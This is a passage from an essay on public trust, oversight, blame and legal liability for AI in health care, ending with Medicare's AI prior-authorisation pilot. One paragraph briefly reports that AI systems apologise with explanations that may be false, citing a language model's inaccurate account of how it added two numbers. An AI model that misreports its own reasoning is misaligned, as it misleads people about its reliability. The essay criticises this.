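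The even split on the fourth question matches the disagreement among philosophers over whether a good record is enough. But none of the questions specified the drawbacks of each answer. Someone who prefers strong evidence to speed might answer differently if she were waiting for a scan and the evidence took three years to collect.

Survey wording also affects how much support AI appears to have. In the Health Foundation's survey, 54% supported using AI for patient care, such as diagnosing illness, and 33% did not. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), a survey of 2,093 UK adults in March 2026, found 37% in favour of AI helping with clinical decisions and 38% against. The second survey's "neither support nor oppose" option, which 23% chose, is a more likely reason for the difference than a shift in opinion over the six months between the surveys. A hospital seeking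 to show public support could truthfully cite only the more favourable figure.

People consistently want humans to check AI decisions. The Health Foundation told half its sample that staff would check the AI's decisions and the other half that they would not. Among those told there would be checks, 50% were happy for AI to choose a medicine or treatment for them and 35% were not. Support was markedly lower among those told there would be no checks, with the largest differences for diagnosis and treatment. In a separate Ipsos survey of 2,214 people for the commission, removing human oversight lowered support for every use of AI.

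A human check in a hospital can be nearly worthless if staff defer to the system. Patients who hear that "a doctor reviews every result" will probably imagine the doctor forming an independent opinion. If the doctor has already seen the system's answer and has 20 seconds to approve it, the statement is true but misleading.

In *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care*, Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026) combine the Health Foundation's polling with public workshops. They conclude that most participants support AI in health care only if there are strong safeguards, with accuracy and human oversight essential.

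### What people do

Many people already use AI for health advice without any of these safeguards. In the King's College London survey, 15% of the public had asked a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service. Of those who had used one for health advice, 21% had at some point decided against seeing a professional because of its response. The survey can't show how many of them needed a doctor, though some will have had only minor illnesses.

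The youngest adults are the hardest to summarise. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, 88% had used a chatbot, yet 49% opposed AI in clinical decisions, the highest share of any age group. But only 21% of them thought that a professional must always review AI's decisions about their care, compared with 47% of people aged 65 and over. No single question about "trust in AI" would have captured all of this. (The survey included only 222 people in the youngest group.)

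Experience may make people more comfortable. Of the 171 people who knew that a professional had used a chatbot during their consultation, 54% were comfortable with it, while 24% of everyone else thought they would be. The two groups may have differed to begin with, and a doctor who mentions using a chatbot may also be good at explaining why. Still, the Health Foundation reviewed 32 British studies for the commission and found that most research on this subject relies on people imagining AI they have never encountered.

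The gap between trust and use extends beyond Britain. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Willingness to trust was higher in emerging economies (57%) than in advanced ones (39%). High use is therefore poor evidence that people think a system deserves their trust. They may rely on it because it is free, quick or the only help available.

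### Trusting the system or those who run it

Some of what looks like trust in AI is trust in the organisation behind it. In the Ipsos survey for the commission, people had relatively little trust in health advice from consumer chatbots, but considerably more if the NHS or a health professional provided the AI. People in the focus groups worried about companies' commercial motives and how companies would use health data. In the King's College London survey, 76% of people wanted official approval and regulation of AI tools used in patient care, even if this slowed adoption.

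Patients have good reason to consider who is offering a system, because most of them can't test it and the NHS could. Rathkopf and Heinrichs prefer this trust in institutions to trust in the technology itself, but it is justified only if the institutions check the systems properly. A hospital that endorses a system it has hardly tested gains patients' confidence without having earned it.

People may also overestimate how much checking is needed because they overestimate how much AI is already in use. They typically guessed that 39% of GPs use AI for clinical decisions, but the figure in a 2025 survey of GPs was 8%.

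### How much safer than a person?

Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities for AI* reports that people at the public workshops in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be with enough time. Many people in the commission's survey wanted AI to be as safe as the best professionals, or safer. A consistent minority thought it would never be safe enough.

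King's College London asked people when AI could make decisions about people's care without a professional's review. Respondents could choose several answers: 23% chose "once AI has been proven as accurate as healthcare professionals", 23% chose "more accurate", and 36% said a professional must always review the decision. None of these surveys included a question about how many times safer AI would have to be.

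In a 2019 study in China, Peng Liu and colleagues asked people to judge different levels of traffic risk and estimated that driverless cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to accept them. In 2021, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan suggested that one reason is that most people think they drive better than average. Someone who believes she is safer than most drivers has little reason to switch to a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver.

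These numbers may not carry over to medicine, where few people think they could do the job better themselves. Nurses working without the hospital's triage tool put nine of 3,000 urgent patients in the slowest queue in a year. If people demanded that the tool be four and a half times as safe, it could do this to only two. By the rule of three, the hospital would need 4,500 urgent cases without such a mistake to show that the tool met this standard, which would take 18 months. A tool with a true rate of three mistakes a year would fail the standard, although using it would spare about six patients a year.

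Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation made a similar argument about cars in 2017. In most of the futures they modelled, allowing driverless cars on the road when they were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones. The argument assumes that people would tolerate the crashes. If an early disaster turned the public against driverless cars for ten years, waiting might save more lives.

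People may want a safety margin because test results may make a system look safer than it is, and because a fault may appear in every hospital that uses it. But a hospital can address these concerns more directly by testing under working conditions and limiting how many patients one fault can reach. Requiring a system to be "five times safer" on average would do neither, and a system could meet that requirement while failing one small group of patients badly.

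Few people would let AI make the final decision just because it is more accurate. Asked what should happen if an NHS-approved system disagreed with their doctor's diagnosis, 55% wanted a second doctor to review the case and 26% wanted their own doctor to decide. Just 7% wanted to follow the AI if evidence showed that it was more accurate in such cases. This caution needn't be prejudice, because a disagreement is a good reason to look again. People also judge doctors by their circumstances. The share who trusted a doctor more than AI to predict which patients were at risk of a stroke fell from 58% to 45% when respondents were told the doctor was at the end of a long, busy shift.

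### Whom people blame

King's College London asked people whom they would hold most responsible if a doctor used AI to read a scan and a health problem was missed.

| Most responsible | Share of the public |
|---|---|
| The doctor or other professional using the AI | 34% |
| The NHS trust or hospital that introduced it | 24% |
| No single party, because responsibility is shared | 20% |
| The regulators that approved it | 10% |
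| The company that developed it | 6% |

The survey had no question about the same mistake made without AI, so it can't show whether AI shifts the blame. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2025. They had about 1,300 US adults act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient if the radiologist had used no AI. When an AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, a drop that may be due to chance. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it, 73% sided with the patient. The lung cancer case followed the same pattern.

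A radiologist who knows this has a good reason to agree with the machine. Accepting a wrong answer puts her in no more legal danger than before, but overruling a right one puts her in much more. Liability could therefore weaken the independent judgement that makes her a useful check. Jurors were more lenient when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms, so a hospital's error profile for a system may help protect staff who have good reasons to disagree with it. However, the experiment used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another.

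People also tend to blame the human more than the machine when both fail. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported experiments about cars in which either the driver or the software could correct the other's mistake. When neither did, people blamed the driver more.

Clinicians fear being blamed for errors that software and working conditions helped to cause. At one of the commission's meetings, with eight organisations that mostly sell or develop AI for health care, participants worried that professionals could become "liability sinks" in this way. They favoured clearer guidance on where a company's responsibility ends, rather than new legislation, which may reflect their commercial interests. At a second meeting, with 18 organisations including law firms, regulators and medical defence unions, participants observed that companies can make the problem worse by describing a product as "decision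 support". The label implies that the doctor made the decision, even if the doctor had little time or information to make it.

In England, patients normally bring a claim for negligent hospital care against the NHS trust, not the individual doctor. The professional the public is most likely to blame may therefore not have to pay the compensation, but a complaint or investigation can still end their career.

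### Repairing trust

One failure can damage trust in systems that had nothing to do with it. Chiara Longoni and colleagues found in 2023 that after people read about an algorithm wrongly handling benefit claims in one US state, they expected a different state's algorithm to fail too. They generalised less from a mistake by a human official. Generalising from one algorithm to another is partly sensible, since two states may well have bought the same software. If they haven't, a supplier can unfairly lose customers over another supplier's mistake because people assume that all AI systems have the same kind of ability.

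Many AI systems now apologise for their mistakes. In 2021, Taenyun Kim and Hayeon Song tested two kinds of apology from an AI adviser that had given people bad investment advice. Apologies in which the adviser blamed itself restored more trust than those blaming outside circumstances when the adviser seemed human, but less when it seemed like a machine. A company could use this result to choose the apology its customers would find more reassuring. But neither apology is evidence that the adviser has improved, and the explanation may be false, like the language model's account of how it added 36 and 59. If trust recovers while reliability stays the same, trust is less well calibrated than before.

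An apology from the institution can mean more, because the institution can promise to change something and pay for the damage. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors, apologising, and offering compensation where care had been unreasonable. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole decline, but disclosure didn't lead to the increase in lawsuits that hospital lawyers tend to fear.

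One feature of the Michigan programme, which did not involve AI, would fit AI badly. The hospitals paid when care had been unreasonable and defended themselves when it had been reasonable, so a patient harmed by an error nobody could have predicted might get a sincere apology but no money.

### Can anyone be at fault for a strange error?

Suppose the triage tool suggests the slowest queue for a man with a burst artery because the nurse's note contains a certain abbreviation. The nurse is busy and accepts the suggestion, and the man dies. The tool had passed its tests, and nobody knew that the abbreviation affected its suggestions.

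Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that it may be hard to find anyone culpable, meaning open to moral blame, for a strange error. On most philosophical accounts, people are culpable only if they were aware of the likely consequences of their actions and of the moral importance of those consequences. People lack this awareness when an error is strange, because they cannot foresee what will trigger it or what the wrong answer will be. Engineers may know that their system makes such errors but be unable to predict a particular one.

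A doctor who never reads the warnings about a drug is to blame for not knowing them. But people are to blame for their ignorance only if they neglected a step that would have cured it, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs hold that no such step exists for strange errors until someone has a general theory of what triggers them.

They still hold some of the people involved culpable. Many of a system's errors are ordinary, and anyone who fails to study those, or ignores the results when deciding where to use the system, is culpable for them. They also concede that once people know strange errors occur, they can plan for errors they can't describe. A hospital that makes no such plans is culpable for that failure, even if it couldn't have foreseen the abbreviation. Developers and hospitals that conceal the risk from patients are also culpable, because patients may need to hear about strange errors before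 they can give informed consent.

The reply is stronger than it may look, because a hospital can take precautions without foreseeing the trigger. It can have a nurse independently assess a sample of cases, limit the tool to certain patients, or have someone recheck people who have waited an hour. If one of these steps would have saved the man, omitting it was a familiar kind of failure. The claim that nothing could have revealed the error may also be too strong in some cases. A supplier that tested the tool on a few thousand reworded notes might have found the abbreviation in an afternoon, and if such testing is standard by then, skipping it is negligent.

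English law already separates the kind of harm from the way it comes about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1963, Post Office workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole and was badly burned in an explosion. The Post Office was liable because burns from the lamps were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. A court might similarly hold that a triage tool sending an urgent patient to the wrong queue is foreseeable, whatever strange feature of the note caused the error. The patient's family would still have to show that the hospital had failed to take reasonable care.

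Other cases will leave nobody to blame even after a fair inquiry. Rathkopf and Heinrichs accept that some of these may create what the philosopher John Danaher calls a retribution gap, where a victim wants someone punished but nobody deserves it. They think people may have to give up some of their retributive habits. It would be a mistake to fill the gap by punishing the nurse, who happened to be nearest, or to make the family's compensation depend on whether someone can be blamed.

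### What a patient has to prove

To win a negligence claim, the man's family has to prove that someone owed him a duty of care, that they fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused his death. AI can make each step harder. According to the lawyers and clinicians at the commission's second meeting, patients may not know that AI influenced their care, the system's reasoning can be impossible to trace, and its behaviour may have changed since the mistake. Several organisations may also have contributed to the mistake, because often one company builds the general model, another adapts it for medicine, and a hospital decides how to use it.

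In early 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, consulted on a draft statement about harm from AI. The draft starts from the position that an AI system is not a legal person and so can't be liable. Responsibility has to rest with people or companies under existing rules such as negligence. This prevents a company from shifting the blame to its software, but a victim may still find that no one was careless.

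Under product liability law, such as the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, people harmed by a defective product do not have to prove that the producer was careless. But it is unclear whether software supplied on its own counts as a product. The Act also gives producers a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time would not have allowed them to discover the defect, and this defence seems well suited to cases where an AI system makes a strange error.

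The European Union's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect if one is at least likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove. Producers can still avoid liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. The rules therefore help victims more when a defect is hard to prove than when nobody could have found it.

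A claim can fail because causation can't be proved, even when somebody was plainly careless. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless. The resulting delay in treatment reduced his chance of being cured of cancer from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have been cured anyway. Many missed diagnoses are like this. If an AI delayed treatment for a thousand such patients, about 170 fewer could be cured, and no individual patient would be able to prove that the delay was the reason.

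### Compensation without fault

Rathkopf and Heinrichs want ways to compensate victims that don't depend on finding a culpable party. Attempts to establish blame and hold bad actors liable would continue in parallel. Several models for this exist outside AI.

New Zealand's accident compensation scheme pays for injuries caused by medical treatment whether or not anyone was careless, and in return largely prevents patients from suing for damages. Britain's scheme for people severely disabled by certain vaccines paid a flat £120,000 as of 2025, but only to those who were at least 60% disabled. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer compensate people injured when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

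| | Negligence | Product liability | No-fault scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim must show | Carelessness that caused harm | A defect that caused harm | Harm of a kind the scheme covers |
| Unforeseeable strange error | Probably no payment | The producer may have a defence | Payment, if the scheme covers it |
| Usual weakness | Slow and expensive | Hard to apply to software | Payments may be low or have strict thresholds |

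The driverless car model looks the most suitable for AI in hospitals. The victim gets paid first, and organisations with lawyers and access to the system's records argue about responsibility afterwards. But a car crash is usually obvious, while a patient may never learn that a system put her in the wrong queue. The hospital would need a duty to tell her and to keep records of what the system suggested.

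Such a scheme need not be expensive. Suppose that the triage tool's mistakes cause lasting harm to two patients a year, and the average payment is £150,000. Spread over 60,000 patients, that comes to £5 each, before administrative costs. (These figures are invented, and one case of severe brain damage could cost millions.)

But if every supplier pays the same £5, a careful one gains nothing from having a safer product. The scheme could charge suppliers and hospitals according to their records. It should also pass every case to someone who looks for patterns, because two payments for similar errors in different hospitals may be the first sign of a shared fault. Under negligence law, each hospital might settle its case confidentially and never hear about the other's.

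A compensation fund only for AI errors would also raise a question of fairness. If a nurse puts one urgent patient in the slowest queue by an honest mistake and the software does the same to another, the two families suffer the same loss. Compensating only the second family might be justified if the hospital introduced the software partly to save money, or because the first family at least has a person to question. New Zealand avoids the problem by covering treatment injuries in general, but most countries would not undertake such a large reform because of AI.

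No-fault schemes don't end disputes about causation either. Someone still has to decide whether a patient died because they were put in the wrong queue or would have died anyway. A scheme could pay in proportion to the lost chance, which would have given the man in *Gregg v Scott* something for the 17-percentage-point fall in his chance of a cure.

### Medicare's pilot, and refusals that are hard to contest

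AI systems can cause harm through decisions about paying for treatment as well as through wrong diagnoses. In January 2026 Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a pilot in six states in which technology companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments. These include skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Doctors can ask for approval before they treat a patient or have the claim reviewed afterwards.

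The agency that runs Medicare has a reasonable case for the pilot. It left out emergency care and chose treatments it considers prone to fraud, waste or overuse. Some of these treatments can harm patients who don't need them. Licensed clinicians, not machines, must make any final decision that a treatment doesn't qualify, and the companies' pay depends partly on the quality of their work.

But the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse. A clinician who reviews the software's suggestion may defer to it, as radiologists do. A patient who gets a refusal can't tell how much of it was the clinician's own judgement unless someone tells her, so she may not think to ask whether the software misread her records.

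Her routes for challenging the refusal are also weaker than they first appear. Her doctor can resubmit the request as often as he likes and discuss it with a reviewer. But a formal appeal is possible only after he has provided the treatment and Medicare has refused the claim. Many patients and doctors won't take that financial risk, so some refusals will never reach an independent reviewer.

It is too early to say what the pilot has done to trust, but experience with private Medicare plans suggests what a weak appeal route can hide. The health policy organisation KFF calculated that in 2023 people appealed only 11.7% of these plans' refusals to approve treatment in advance, and that the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that people did appeal. For every 1,000 refusals, that is 117 appeals and about 96 reversals. People presumably appeal the most doubtful refusals, so the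 other 883 were probably more often right. Even if only one in ten was wrong, though, another 88 people went without treatment they should have had, and they don't appear in any count of the plans' errors. (Many of these refusals will have involved no AI.)

British patients also have little way of knowing when to object. In the King's College London survey, between 58% and 63% of people thought patients should be told in advance about each of four uses of AI in the NHS and allowed to opt out. Yet the Patients Association, a charity, reports that only 10% of patients say they were clearly informed when AI was used in their care. The NHS does not have to let patients opt out of AI that helps staff deliver care, and general privacy notices can be enough to meet its duty to inform them.

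Letting people opt out of every tool may be impractical, but giving them clear notice is easy. A letter refusing treatment could state that software contributed to the decision, list the facts the software used and name a person who can change the result. The organisation should also have independent experts review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appeals, because otherwise a system that wrongly refuses people who don't complain will seem reliable.
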